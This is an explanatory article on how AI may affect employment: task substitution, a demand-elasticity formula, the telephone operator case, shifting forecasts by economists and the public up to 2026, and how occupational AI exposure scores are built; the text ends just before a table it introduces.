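# Which jobs are at risk from AI, and how expectations changed

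## How automating a task affects a job

Artificial intelligence (AI) now does many tasks that people do for a living, such as drafting letters, writing computer code, answering customers and reading medical scans. Economists disagree about how many jobs this will eliminate, and part of the disagreement comes from confusing what AI can do with what employers have done with it and with what has happened to employment. An employer has to adopt the software and then give it work that people used to do before the number of jobs can rise or fall. *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (2026), a paper on AI in organisations, treats these as separate stages. An exposure score estimates how much of an occupation's work AI could do or speed up, so it describes only the beginning of this sequence.

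### Tasks inside a job

Economists who study automation mostly treat an occupation as a bundle of tasks, or separate activities. An accounting clerk, for example, records transactions, reconciles statements and compiles reports. If a firm gives its clerk an AI system that reads invoices and enters them in the ledger, the system substitutes for the clerk in that task. It may also complement the rest of the job, because a clerk who no longer types in invoices has more time to find out why the books don't balance. Displacement happens only if the firm ends up with fewer clerks, either because it dismisses some or doesn't hire the next one.

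Which of these happens depends a lot on how engineers design the tool. In *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026) imagine three AI tools for aircraft mechanics, a trade that requires vocational training and a federal certificate. One uses a helmet camera to guide an untrained person through each inspection and repair, so the airline no longer needs the training. Another takes test data and photographs from a trained mechanic, suggests what to check next and fills in the paperwork, so the mechanic can do more with the same training. The economists expect AI to work better in the assisting role, because a tool that replaces an expert has to be almost flawless, while a tool that assists one, such as a doctor's stethoscope, can be useful without being so reliable. The argument depends on AI making mistakes that people have to catch, so it weakens in any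 task where those mistakes become rare.

### Labour saved, prices and sales

When AI takes over a task, the effect on employment depends on how much labour it saves, whether the price of the product falls, how much more of it customers then buy, and whether new tasks appear for people to do. The first three factors can be combined in a short formula.

Take a town whose bookkeeping firms together employ 100 clerks, and suppose AI reduces the labour in each set of accounts by a share *s*. Each set now takes (1 − s) times as much labour as before. If labour is the firms' only cost, wages stay put and competition makes the firms pass on the whole saving, the price also falls to (1 − s) times its old level. Customers respond by buying more. How much more depends on the elasticity of demand, *e*, which is the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by one percent. With a constant elasticity,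 sales grow by a factor of (1 − s)^(−e). Employment is the labour in each set of accounts times the number of sets sold, so:

new employment ÷ old employment = (1 − s) × (1 − s)^(−e) = (1 − s)^(1 − e)

For a labour saving of 30%, the formula gives these results:

| Elasticity of demand | Sets of accounts sold | Clerks employed (100 before) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | up 20% | 84 |
| 1 | up 43% | 100 |
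| 1.5 | up 71% | 120 |

So the same software lowers employment by about 16% in one market and raises it by about 20% in another. The dividing line is an elasticity of demand of 1, because customers then spend the same total on bookkeeping whatever its price. All of that spending goes on wages, so it pays for the same number of clerks.

This relation can explain why American textile, steel and car makers added workers for decades while machines were cutting the labour in each yard of cloth or ton of steel, then shed workers as the machines kept improving. Bessen (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*, traces the reversal to demand. When cloth is expensive and most people own little of it, a price cut raises sales a great deal, but it hardly raises them at all once people have all the clothes and curtains they want. During the nineteenth century, output per worker in American cotton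 mills rose nearly thirtyfold, but people bought a hundred times as much cotton cloth, so the mills needed more workers. Bessen roughly estimates that the elasticity of demand fell from 2.13 in 1810 to 0.02 in 1995 for cotton, from 3.49 in 1860 to 0.16 in 1982 for steel, and from 6.77 in 1910 to 0.15 in 2007 for cars. In the formula above, a 30% labour saving raises employment by about half at cotton's 1810 elasticity but cuts it by almost 30% at the 1995 elasticity.

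AI's effect on jobs depends a lot on how much unmet demand there is for what the exposed workers produce. A company has to file one set of annual accounts however cheap they get, but it might well want more software, or more analysis of its own sales, if the price fell. Nobody knows these price elasticities in advance, and there is little history from which to estimate them for services that AI is only now making cheap.

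### What the formula leaves out

Labour is never the only cost. If wages make up half of what a set of accounts costs, a 30% labour saving lowers the price by only 15%. At an elasticity of 1.5 the town then ends up with about 89 clerks, where the simple formula promised 120. The result is the same if labour is the only cost but the firms keep half the saving as profit. If they keep all of it, the price doesn't move, no one buys more bookkeeping, and 30 clerks' worth of work is gone. (The owners will spend or invest their profits somewhere, which may create jobs, though probably not for bookkeepers.)

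*Automation and New Tasks* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2019) uses the term "so-so technologies" for machines that do a task only slightly more cheaply than the workers they replace. These machines displace people but barely lower prices, so sales don't rise to make up for the lost jobs. The paper's example is automated customer service, which replaced human agents without, in most people's judgement, improving the service. By this reasoning, a mediocre AI system can reduce employment more than a brilliant one, as long as the brilliant one still leaves people work to do.

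When AI does the whole of a job, higher demand no longer creates work for people in that job. The formula is badly misleading here. At an elasticity of 1.5, it predicts that a 99% labour saving will multiply employment by ten, which would require customers to buy a thousand times as much. At 100%, employment falls to zero. Full automation of an occupation has been rare, however. Bessen followed the 271 occupations listed in the 1950 US census up to 2010 and found only one, elevator operator, whose disappearance he could attribute largely to automation. Others disappeared because people stopped wanting the service (boardinghouse keepers) or because a different technology made it obsolete (telegraph operators). He expected AI to automate jobs only partially for the next ten or twenty years and left open what would happen after that. He was also writing about systems far weaker than those of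 2026, so the historical record is less reliable evidence about current AI than about past machines.

The formula also assumes that the extra output needs people in the same proportion as the rest. *Displacement Is Endogenous* (2026) drops this assumption. It simulates a labour market in which AI workers apply for positions alongside humans, so they can also fill the jobs that growth creates. At an elasticity of 1.5, where the simple formula has employment rising, unemployment in the simulation rises by 7.2 percentage points. The increase is 0.7 points at an elasticity of 4, and at 8 it is 0.3 points, too small to distinguish from zero. The sizes of these effects are specific to the model and aren't forecasts, but the results show that an elasticity above 1 can be relied on to protect jobs only where AI helps with part of the work.

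Technology also creates new tasks, which raise the demand for labour. Computers took over filing and calculation but also created work designing databases and securing networks. Acemoglu and Restrepo call the loss of old tasks the displacement effect and the arrival of new ones the reinstatement effect, and they estimated both for the United States. From 1947 to 1987, displacement lowered the demand for labour by 0.48% a year and reinstatement raised it by 0.47%. From 1987 to 2017, displacement lowered it by 0.70% a year and reinstatement raised it by only 0.35%. They inferred these figures from changes in the share of each industry's income that goes to workers and assumed competitive markets, so a rise in companies' market power could be mistaken for automation. More direct evidence of new work comes from the MIT Stone Center's *What makes new work different from more work?*, which reports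 that 18% of US workers between 2011 and 2023 held jobs that had not existed before 1970. New work often goes to different people from those who lost the old work.

### Unfilled vacancies and lower pay

An employer who needs 84 clerks where there used to be 100 doesn't have to dismiss anyone. The firm can leave jobs unfilled as people retire, move away or find better work. How fast the workforce shrinks depends on turnover. *Answering the Call of Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2024) cites internal memos from AT&T, the company that ran most of the American telephone network, which put turnover among its operators at up to 40% a year. At that rate, a workforce of 100 shrinks to 84 in about five months without layoffs. The applicants who would have been hired lose out, though most will never know it, and layoff counts don't include them.

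The simulation in *Displacement Is Endogenous* separates the effects of reduced hiring from those of layoffs. At an elasticity of 1.5, it ends with an average of 21.6 fewer people in work than it would have had without AI, 13.0 because of reduced hiring and 8.6 because of layoffs. At an elasticity of 2, layoffs account for the larger share, so reduced hiring is not always the main cause. SIEPR, Stanford University's institute for economic policy research, reported in 2026 that human resources executives at real employers see the effects of AI more in merged roles and avoided hiring.

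Automation can affect pay as well as the number of jobs. It directly changes the total amount employers are willing to spend on a kind of labour. When that total falls, the number of jobs falls and wages stay about the same if workers can easily move to other work. If they can't, more of them stay and accept lower pay. An occupation can therefore keep the same number of workers but pay them less.

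Wages and employment can even move in opposite directions. In *Beyond Job Displacement*, Autor and Thompson (2026) compare two office jobs that computers transformed between 1980 and 2018. Accounting clerks' wages rose by 39% while their employment fell by 32%. Inventory clerks' wages fell by 13% while their employment rose by 175%. They attribute the difference to which tasks were automated. Accounting software took over filing and simple arithmetic but left the difficult reconciliations, so fewer people qualified for the job and those who did could ask for higher pay. Stock systems and handheld scanners took over tracking and pricing calculations, which had required training, and left counting and shelving, which nearly anyone can do. Across 303 occupations, they found that wages rose by about 18% when the expertise a job required rose by one standard deviation (a measure of the typical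 spread between occupations).

Expertise probably doesn't fully explain what happened to the inventory clerks, because online retailers were building warehouses in those years and would have needed more clerks anyway. But the comparison shows that we can't assume a shrinking occupation is badly paid or a growing one is a success. Total pay to accounting clerks fell by only about 5%, if their hours stayed the same, because there were 32% fewer of them but each earned 39% more.

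### The telephone operators

In 1920 telephone operator was one of the most common jobs for American women. Operators connected each call by hand, plugging wires into a switchboard. Over the next twenty years AT&T installed mechanical switches in more than half of the national network, and callers there began dialling local numbers themselves. This is one of the clearest historical cases of machines replacing workers at a task. Towns changed over at different dates, so Feigenbaum and Gross could compare towns that had switched to dial with similar towns that hadn't.

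The number of young women working as operators fell by 50% to 80% after a town's changeover, but the young women who came of age there afterwards were as likely to have a job as those elsewhere. They became typists and secretaries, or went into lower-paid work such as serving food. Nationally, about 92,000 white, American-born women aged 16 to 25 (the group from which AT&T mostly hired) worked as operators for telephone companies in 1920. By 1940 that number had fallen to about 42,000, while the number of women in this group with any job had risen from 2.3 million to 3.0 million. The population was also growing, so the comparison between towns is stronger evidence.

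Feigenbaum and Gross found that dial switching did little for productivity, and that most of the growth in secretarial jobs came in industries that had not employed secretaries before. They read this as new work appearing where labour had become available. This is the reinstatement effect, which doesn't depend on the elasticity of demand for telephone calls, so cheaper calls don't seem to have caused the recovery. The recovery was weaker in manufacturing towns and in places that the Great Depression had hit hard.

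The women who already worked as operators did worse. Feigenbaum and Gross traced operators from one census to the next, ten years later. If their town switched to dial in between, operators who were over 25 at the first census were about 7 percentage points less likely to be working at the second than similar operators in towns without dial. The former operators who did work were more likely to be in lower-paying occupations. The occupation took decades to disappear. The economist Timothy Taylor writes on his blog, Conversable Economist, that the United States still had 350,000 switchboard operators in 1950.

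Telephone operators made up roughly 2% of the female workforce in 1920, and Feigenbaum and Gross acknowledge that technologies such as AI affect a much larger share of employment. The offices that hired young women as typists in the 1930s also had no machine that could type on its own, but a clerk who loses work to AI may have to apply to offices that use the same software.

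## How expert and public opinion changed

In the 2010s most economists expected new machines to cost some people their jobs without leaving the country short of work, much as AT&T's switches had done. In February 2014 the Initiative on Global Markets, a research centre at the University of Chicago, surveyed its panel of prominent American economists. More than three-quarters agreed that automation had not historically reduced employment in the United States, according to the Washington Examiner's *Economists*. Daron Acemoglu agreed, and David Autor agreed strongly but added that automation could reduce employment temporarily (Initiative on Global Markets, 2014). The panel worried more about pay. A third of its members thought computers and automation were a central reason why middle wages had stagnated, and no other answer drew more votes.

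Technology specialists were less sure. In the same year, the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, asked a range of experts whether AI and robots would displace more jobs than they created by 2025. According to Barker's *Pew Report on the Effect of Technology on Jobs*, 48% said yes and 52% said no. Pew didn't draw a representative sample, so the exact split means little, but pessimism about jobs was clearly common years before people used chatbots at work.

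### AI as an assistant

Technology companies sold the first widely used generative AI products as assistants. In June 2021 GitHub, a Microsoft subsidiary that stores programmers' code, launched a code-writing tool called Copilot. It advertised the tool as a "pair programmer", a term that comes from two programmers working together at one screen. In March 2023 Microsoft gave the name Copilot to the AI in Word, Excel and its other office programs. The name implied that the programmer or office worker would stay in charge, like a captain flying with a copilot.

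In the same period people began to say that AI won't take your job but a person using AI will. The economist Richard Baldwin gave the best-known version at a World Economic Forum meeting in 2023. Radiologists already had their own version. After Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, forecast in 2016 that AI would soon outperform them, the Stanford radiologist Curtis Langlotz replied that radiologists who use AI would replace radiologists who don't. People usually say this to reassure others, but it is compatible with large job losses. If one bookkeeper using AI can do the work of two and sales don't grow, the second bookkeeper loses her job.

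Most of the European economists who answered a panel survey in May 2023 still did not expect AI to raise unemployment in rich countries over the next decade. Of the 29 respondents in Ilzetzki and Jain (2023), *Artificial Intelligence and the Economy*, 63% expected no effect, 27% expected unemployment to rise, and two people thought it might fall. One panellist, Michael Wickens, predicted that people would keep their jobs and work shorter hours, as they had after earlier inventions. The economics website VoxEU reported that more than half the panel had little confidence in their answers.

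### The public moved first

By then public opinion had started to turn. In December 2022, a few weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT, 38% of Americans told Pew that the growing use of AI in daily life made them more concerned than excited. By August 2023 the share was 52%. It has barely moved since, according to the yearly figures in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (Park, 2026).

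That question covers every use of AI, from medicine to schoolwork. The record of opinion on AI and jobs is shorter. Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026) compares answers from August 2024 and June 2026 to a question about the number of jobs in the United States over the next 20 years. Quinnipiac University has polled Americans about AI and job opportunities, and the advocacy group TechEquity reports the results in *AI & Jobs*. Gallup asks workers whether they worry that technology could make their own job obsolete, and *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) reports the answers.

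| Poll | Expectation or fear | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, all adults | AI will lead to fewer jobs | 64% (August 2024) | 71% (June 2026) |
| Park, adults under 30 | AI will lead to fewer jobs | 61% (2024) | 73% (2026) |
| Quinnipiac, in TechEquity | AI will reduce job opportunities | 56% (April 2025) | 70% (March 2026) |
| Gallup, in Saad | Technology could make my job obsolete | 20% (2025) | 27% (2026) |

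Nearly two-thirds of Americans already expected AI to lead to fewer jobs in August 2024. The best-known warnings from technology executives came later, so they can't have created this majority, though they may have helped it grow. In both 2024 and 2026, only 5% of Pew's respondents expected AI to lead to more jobs. Over the same period, the share expecting little difference fell from 14% to 10%, and the share who weren't sure fell from 16% to 14%. Adults under 30 went from slightly less pessimistic than average to slightly more pessimistic.

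Quinnipiac's first figure is lower than Pew's even though it is more recent, probably because the pollsters worded their questions differently. The changes within each poll are more informative than the gaps between polls, and those changes all go in the same direction.

Far fewer people fear for their own job than expect fewer jobs overall. Some of this may be wishful thinking, but the two beliefs are compatible. Suppose AI eliminated one job in ten over 20 years. Everyone who foresaw this would tell Pew that they expected fewer jobs, and nine in ten of them could truthfully tell Gallup that their own job was safe. Gallup also asks only workers, some of whom will retire long before the end of the 20-year period Pew asks about. Still, the rise of seven percentage points in one year is large for a question about people's own work.

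On balance, Americans expect AI to speed up economic growth but not to create more jobs. In October 2026 the polling company CivicScience surveyed more than 7,300 adults online for the news site Axios. Berkowitz (2026), in *Americans expect a jobless AI boom*, reports the results as net scores, the percentage of positive answers minus the percentage of negative ones. The statement that AI will speed up economic growth scored +10, and the statement that it will create more jobs scored −30.4.

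### The executives' warnings of 2025

In 2025 the heads of several AI companies shifted from talking mainly about assistants to predicting large job losses. Dario Amodei of Anthropic warned that AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs and push unemployment to between 10% and 20% within five years. Sam Altman of OpenAI predicted that "whole classes of jobs" would disappear while the world grew much richer. The investor Vinod Khosla expected AI to replace 80% of jobs by 2030, and Elon Musk has said that it will make work optional.

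These people sell AI or invest in it, and they profit if customers believe it can do this much. That is a reason to discount the numbers, although a company that wanted only to please customers and regulators might have chosen a less frightening message. Buyers of AI gave warnings too. Jamie Dimon, head of the bank JPMorgan Chase, said that AI "will eliminate jobs" and that people should stop sticking their heads in the sand.

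Khosla's forecast covers nearly the whole economy, while Amodei's first figure covers entry-level office workers, who are a small part of the workforce. Altman gave no number, so his forecast is hard to disprove.

### Economists change their minds

AI researchers brought their forecasts forward before most economists did. Between two surveys of the field a year apart, the median forecast for when AI will outperform people at every task moved 13 years earlier, to 2047. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) adds that the median date for the full automation of labour moved from 2164 to 2116. A 48-year shift in one year suggests that the researchers' dates were never very firm, though both moved earlier.

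The New York Times described the change among economists on 3 April 2026, in an article that the Oman Observer reprinted as *Economists once dismissed the AI job threat, but not anymore* (2026). Economists used to attribute rising unemployment among young graduates to high interest rates, and they suspected that firms blaming layoffs on AI were covering up bad management. By the spring of 2026 most of them still saw little evidence that AI was disrupting the job market, but they had begun to think it soon might.

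Alex Imas, an economist at the University of Chicago, changed his mind in late 2024. He had found ChatGPT important but too unreliable for most professional work. Then OpenAI released a reasoning model, which was more reliable on a much wider range of problems because it worked through each question step by step before answering. Imas began to think of AI as a possible "industrial revolution-scale event". Others changed their minds in the winter of 2025–26, when they tried Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for writing software, and other AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks on their own.

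Molly Kinder, who studies AI at the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, used to hire students and recent graduates for basic research, the kind of work she had done early in her own career. After trying the new tools, she concluded that Claude could do everything a college student could bring to her team. If she stops hiring students, the change won't appear in layoff counts. She thinks that more senior jobs, where people deal with clients or make strategic decisions, may be safe for now.

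Imas and Kinder were reacting to what AI could do, not to new employment figures, and we can't infer much from one think tank team about how many employers will make the same choice. Martha Gimbel, who directs the Budget Lab at Yale, a policy research centre, thinks the debate has focused too much on capabilities. She points out that many hospitals kept paper records for decades after they could have switched to digital ones, and that companies had videoconferencing for years before the pandemic made them use it.

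Erik Brynjolfsson of Stanford agrees that new technology can take decades to show up in productivity, but he doesn't expect AI to take that long. The Times article mentions one reason he could be right. Nearly a fifth of American companies told the Census Bureau that they had used AI in the previous two weeks, and workers reported higher rates, which suggests that many started using it without waiting for their employers. But a firm can answer yes to the Census question even if its only use of AI is one employee editing emails with a chatbot.

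The timing of job losses from AI could also depend on the next recession. Gita Gopinath, an economist at Harvard, raised this possibility at a panel in March 2026 (Harvard University, *Economists weigh consequences of war, tariffs, AI*, 2026). After the 2008 financial crisis, many firms automated work instead of rehiring the people they had dismissed. Gopinath considers the threat from AI much bigger and fears that a recession in a few years could bring job losses well beyond those of 2008. If she is right, stable employment figures are weak evidence of what firms will do when they next have to cut costs.

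Anton Korinek of the University of Virginia had taken the most extreme possibilities, including AI becoming better than people at every task, seriously for longer than most of his colleagues. He argues that governments designed unemployment insurance for temporary shocks, but the shock from AI may be permanent. He told the Times that he would soon take leave from his university to join Anthropic.

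### What economists and AI experts forecast

Interviews can't show how typical these views are. The most detailed evidence comes from *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), a survey run from October 2025 to February 2026. The final sample had 69 economists, 52 AI experts (27 working in the industry and 25 on AI policy), 38 "superforecasters" with a record of accurate predictions, and 401 members of the public. Respondents took eight hours on average to complete the survey and were paid for their time.

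Respondents first gave probabilities to three scenarios for what AI will be able to do by the end of 2030:

- In the slow scenario AI is a capable assistant. It can handle half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day.
- In the moderate scenario AI can do almost all freelance software jobs that take five days, and driverless taxis can go anywhere a human driver can.
- In the rapid scenario AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks, including the work of software engineers, paralegals, clerks and customer service agents.

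A capability counted only if AI could provide it as cheaply and reliably as people do. The scenarios did not specify whether employers would use it. On average, economists gave the slow scenario a probability of 38.6%, the moderate one 47.4% and the rapid one 14.0%.

They then forecast economic growth and the labour force participation rate, which is the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one. The rate was 62.6% in January 2025. The table shows each group's median forecasts, first taking everything into account and then assuming rapid progress.

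| Group | Chance of moderate or rapid progress | Yearly growth, late 2040s | Growth if progress is rapid | Participation, 2050 | Participation if progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 61% | 2.5% | 3.5% | 58.3% | 55.0% |
| AI experts | 62% | 3.0% | 5.3% | 60.0% | 54.0% |
| Superforecasters | 55% | 2.5% | 4.0% | 58.2% | 54.6% |
| General public | 59% | 2.8% | 4.5% | 60.0% | 57.7% |

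The economists and the AI experts had similar expectations, except that the AI experts predicted much faster growth if AI progress is rapid. Neither group forecast anything like Amodei's unemployment rates. Even in the rapid scenario, economists expected unemployment of about 6%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* points out that this is lower than in the years after the 2008 crisis. Labor force participation is a better guide to lasting losses, because people who give up looking for work no longer count as unemployed. For 2030, the median AI expert forecast participation of 61.1%, close to the economists' 61.0%.

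News reports and summaries often repeat the survey's figure of 10 million lost jobs. Karger and colleagues reached it by comparing two forecasts for 2050. The median economist expected participation of 59.2% if AI progress is slow and 55.0% if it is rapid. The difference is 4.2 percentage points, or roughly 11 million of about 270 million American adults, which they rounded down. The figure therefore assumes rapid progress, which economists considered unlikely. Their all-things-considered forecast of 58.3% is only 0.9 points below the slow scenario, or about 2.4 million people. Most of the decline they expected by 2050 has other causes, such as an ageing population.

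The members of the public in this survey were less gloomy than the opinion polls might suggest. Their median forecast for participation in 2050 was higher than the economists'. So the large majority who tell Pew to expect fewer jobs may have a fairly modest loss in mind. (Adults willing to spend hours on an economic questionnaire may not think like everyone else.)

Economists expected AI to improve a lot but the economy to change little, most often because they thought the economic effects would take time to arrive. Electricity, cars and personal computers all took decades to raise productivity noticeably, because firms had to reorganise around them. Economists also mentioned trade wars, falling immigration and shortages of energy and chips.

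The economists disagreed widely around these medians. When Karger and colleagues combined the individual forecasts for 2050 under rapid progress, they found about a 14% chance of a participation rate below 45%, which would mean tens of millions of people leaving the workforce. For long-run outcomes, the disagreement came more from differences over what very capable AI would do to the economy than from differences over whether it would arrive. Two economists can accept the same forecast of AI's abilities and still expect very different numbers of jobs, for instance because they disagree about the elasticity of demand. This finding points against the economist Tom Cunningham's 2025 argument that forecasters mostly disagree about how fast AI will improve.

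The occupations they worried about were also unexpected. In the rapid scenario, the median economist expected the share of workers in business and analytical office jobs to stay at about 20% until 2050, the share in skilled trades and industrial work to fall from 13% to 8%, and the share in care and service work to rise from 46% to 57%. The superforecasters expected the office share to fall to 16%. Economists expected employment by 2030 to grow among care workers and health professionals and to decline among keyboard clerks and factory assemblers. These predictions showed no relationship with a widely used exposure score. This is weak evidence against the score, because exposure is only one influence on employment and each respondent ranked just ten groups of occupations. It does suggest that economists don't read exposure as a forecast of job losses.

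The sample has weaknesses. The researchers contacted 4,866 economists and AI experts, and about 3% completed the survey. Only two of the 69 economists were people the researchers classed as well known, and the respondents were younger and more often European than the people invited. Reweighting the answers for experience and region moved the long-run participation forecasts somewhat, but the change was well within the range of uncertainty. The survey also closed in February 2026, when some economists had only just begun to try AI agents.

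### From "no effect" to "uncertain"

In May 2026, a University of Chicago panel of prominent economists considered whether AI would substantially raise unemployment in advanced countries over the next ten years. The panel, now run by the university's Clark Center, had looked back at automation in 2014. In the Clark Center's *AI, Jobs, and Education. What Next?* (2026), which weights each answer by the economist's confidence in it, almost two-thirds were uncertain, 25% disagreed and 9% agreed.

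The 2026 poll is not directly comparable with the 2014 vote, because the 2014 question was about the past and the 2026 question was about the future. The European panel of 2023 is a closer comparison, although its members and the wording were different. In 2023 most panellists expected no effect on unemployment. By 2026 the most common answer was that nobody knows. Chicago Booth Review's *Even Economists Aren't Sure What AI Will Do to the Job Market* (2026) also presents the poll as showing that economists are unsure. Economists who expected a substantial rise in unemployment were still a small minority.

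The panellists were more pessimistic about pay. About half expected AI to reduce the earning potential of substantial numbers of highly skilled workers, and 13% disagreed. Several thought unemployment was the wrong measure to watch. Erik Hurst of Chicago commented that when technology displaces workers, labour force participation has historically fallen, and James Stock of Harvard also thought this more likely than a rise in unemployment. Acemoglu repeated his argument that the outcome depends on what kind of AI companies choose to build, and added that they aren't pursuing the kind that helps workers.

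A different group of experts was more pessimistic about the near future. The Indeed Hiring Lab, the research arm of a job-search website, sponsored a 2026 survey of more than 100 American economists and labour market specialists. Of these, 52% expected AI to be at least a mild drag on employment over the next year, while 35% expected a net gain. Pay was again the greater worry, though this depended on education, with 57% expecting downward pressure on the wages of graduates and 34% expecting it for workers without a degree. The two polls don't conflict, because a mild drag on employment is very different from a substantial rise in unemployment.

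In June, The Wall Street Journal's *Economists Weigh In on the Future of Work and AI* (2026) collected predictions from 16 economists, including Acemoglu and Autor. In July, more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including 16 Nobel laureates, signed a four-sentence open letter organised by Stanford's digital economy lab. The letter, which ABC News' *Economists say 'we must act now' on AI's economic impact* (2026) quotes at length, says that AI "may become radically more powerful" within ten years and could cause large-scale job displacement as well as big gains in living standards.

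Some executives from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed too. The letter is much more guarded than the 2025 warnings from the heads of AI companies. It gives no percentages or dates for job losses, and it calls on leaders to steer AI towards complementing people, which assumes that the outcome is still open. Wording that general is easy to sign, so the signatures don't show how many of the signatories expect large losses. In *'We are driving in the fog'*, Lichtenberg (2026) described the economists as admitting that they were flying blind.

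### Disagreement about losses so far

Most of the economists who became more worried did not conclude that AI had already reduced employment. Daniel Rock of the University of Pennsylvania told the Times that he didn't think AI had reached the labour market yet, "but I think it's coming". In the Clark Center's May poll, Anil Kashyap of Chicago said, with little confidence, that a rise in unemployment "does not seem to be happening". His colleague Chad Syverson said the early research showed no sign of lower earnings for highly skilled workers. However, Brynjolfsson and his colleagues at Stanford think payroll records already show employment losses among young workers in exposed jobs.

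Many young people also believe the losses have begun. Berkowitz cites an August 2026 survey in which more than a quarter of young adults said they had lost a job to AI or knew someone who had. It is hard to estimate the number of lost jobs from these answers, because dozens of people may know the same dismissed worker. A person who loses a job may also not know whether AI was the reason.

Published research is just as divided. TechEquity, which criticizes the claim that AI is an unstoppable force, sorted 28 of the publications most cited in news articles and opinion pieces. It counted 13 that find AI is causing or will cause significant job displacement, 13 that find the effect unclear, and two that predict new jobs will make up for any losses. More than half of those in the first group relied on an AI model to judge which tasks AI could do.

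## How exposure scores are made

To make most lists of jobs at risk from AI, researchers take a description of the tasks in each occupation, have people or an AI model judge which of them AI could do, and average the judgements into a score for that occupation. The score depends on what question the raters answer, who the raters are and how the researchers combine the answers. Changing only how they combine the answers can move tens of millions of American workers on or off the list.

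### Frey and Osborne's 47%

The most famous estimate dates from 2013, when two Oxford researchers, the economist Carl Benedikt Frey and the machine-learning specialist Michael Osborne, put the share of American employment at high risk of automation at 47%. They and a group of machine-learning researchers labelled each of 70 occupations as fully automatable or not. Frey and Osborne then used a statistical model to extend these labels to 702 occupations.

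*Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (Steele and Cruz, 2026) describes how Frey and Osborne's model calculated these probabilities. The model used nine ratings from O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations, covering abilities that Frey and Osborne expected to be hard to automate, such as persuasion, originality and finger dexterity. It learned how these ratings related to the verdicts on the 70 occupations, then calculated a probability of full automation for every occupation. Frey and Osborne counted anything above 70% as high risk, and the occupations above that line employed 47% of American workers. Telemarketers and insurance underwriters had the highest probabilities.

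Three years later Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn repeated the exercise for the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, and found that only about 9% of American jobs were at high risk. Frey and Osborne had assumed that everyone in an occupation does the same work. Arntz and her colleagues instead calculated a probability for each worker, using a survey in which workers reported what they did in their jobs. For instance, Frey and Osborne had given bookkeeping clerks a 98% chance of automation, but most clerks in the survey worked in groups or dealt with people face to face.

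Part of the gap between 47% and 9% comes from the 70% cutoff for high risk. Frey and Osborne's probabilities lie mostly towards the two ends of the scale (they average 0.50, with a standard deviation of 0.38). When the calculation accounts for how much people's tasks vary, many jobs move closer to the middle, and a job that drops from 75% to 65% is no longer counted as high risk.

Frey and Osborne estimated what machines could do over perhaps a decade or two, and didn't predict how many jobs would be lost. The first decade ended in 2023 with job losses far smaller than their estimate. In *Labor market impacts of AI*, a report from Anthropic, Massenkoff and McCrory (2026) still used a US unemployment rate of about 4%. They also describe an earlier attempt to measure which jobs could move abroad, which classed roughly a quarter of American jobs as vulnerable. Ten years later, employment in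 most of those jobs was still growing at a healthy rate.

The ranking has aged badly too. Frey and Osborne's probabilities fall steeply as pay rises, while Steele and Cruz find that the newer scores rise with pay, because AI turned out to be better at writing and analysis than at handling objects. They also find that people often use Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, for teaching and advising, where Frey and Osborne expected people to keep their advantage. (In those cases people mostly use it for help and don't hand over the whole task.)

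### The time-halving test

Most recent studies start from the scores in *GPTs are GPTs*, a 2023 paper by Tyna Eloundou and colleagues in a team led from OpenAI. The scores measure exposure to large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT. They are based on 19,265 tasks from O\*NET, each a short statement such as "Authorize drug refills and provide prescription information to pharmacies".

For each task, raters judged whether a language model could let a worker finish in half the time or less without loss of quality. If a chatbot alone was enough, the task counted as directly exposed. A second class covered tasks where the model would need extra software, for example to look up information or process images. All other tasks counted as unexposed. The raters had to assume a model from early 2023, which could process no more than 2,000 words at once and had no information about recent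 events.

Both people and GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, rated the tasks. Neither timed anyone doing the work. Later researchers often use only GPT-4's ratings, as *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?* (2026) does when it compares AI exposure with working conditions.

The last step is to turn task ratings into a score for the occupation. If an occupation has *N* tasks, of which *D* are directly exposed and *S* need extra software, then

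score = (*D* + *w* × *S*) ÷ *N*

where *w* is the credit given to a task that needs software. Eloundou and colleagues reported the result for three values of *w*. Take a clerk with ten tasks, of which four are directly exposed, four need extra software and two are unexposed:

| Credit for tasks that need software | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 ÷ 10 | 0.4 |
| Half | (4 + 2) ÷ 10 | 0.6 |
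| Full | (4 + 4) ÷ 10 | 0.8 |

Most studies give half credit for a speed-up that depends on software nobody has built yet. That weight is a choice that no experiment could settle. Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026) show how much depends on it in *Who Counts as Exposed?*. They counted the American workers whose occupations score above 0.5, first with GPT-4's ratings from 2023 and then with new ratings they collected from seven other AI models.

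| Credit for tasks that need software | Workers above 0.5, 2023 ratings | Workers above 0.5, 2026 ratings |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.5 million | 13.9 million |
| Half | 36.2 million | 39.0 million |
| Full | 74.1 million | 48.7 million |

The 2023 count depends so heavily on the scoring rule because GPT-4 put 41.4% of all tasks in the software class and 13.5% in the directly exposed class. More than 60 occupations, including paralegals, economists and graphic designers, have a half-credit score of exactly 0.500, probably because GPT-4 classified nearly all their tasks as needing extra software. If so, a paralegal's score would be close to 0 under the strictest rule and close to 1 under the most generous one.

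The best-known result of the 2023 paper is that about 80% of American workers have at least a tenth of their tasks exposed, and 19% have at least half. These figures don't show whether AI would substitute for the workers or complement them. To try to find out, Eloundou and colleagues had GPT-4 separately rate how much of each task a model could complete by itself. Steele and Cruz report that these ratings have a correlation of about 0.94 with the half-credit ratings, where 1 would be perfect agreement. So GPT-4 hardly distinguished between speeding up a task and taking it over.

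### High and low scores

*AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues, 2026) gives the half-credit scores for 923 occupations and the average for each of 22 occupational groups. The table shows some of these groups, with one occupation from each.

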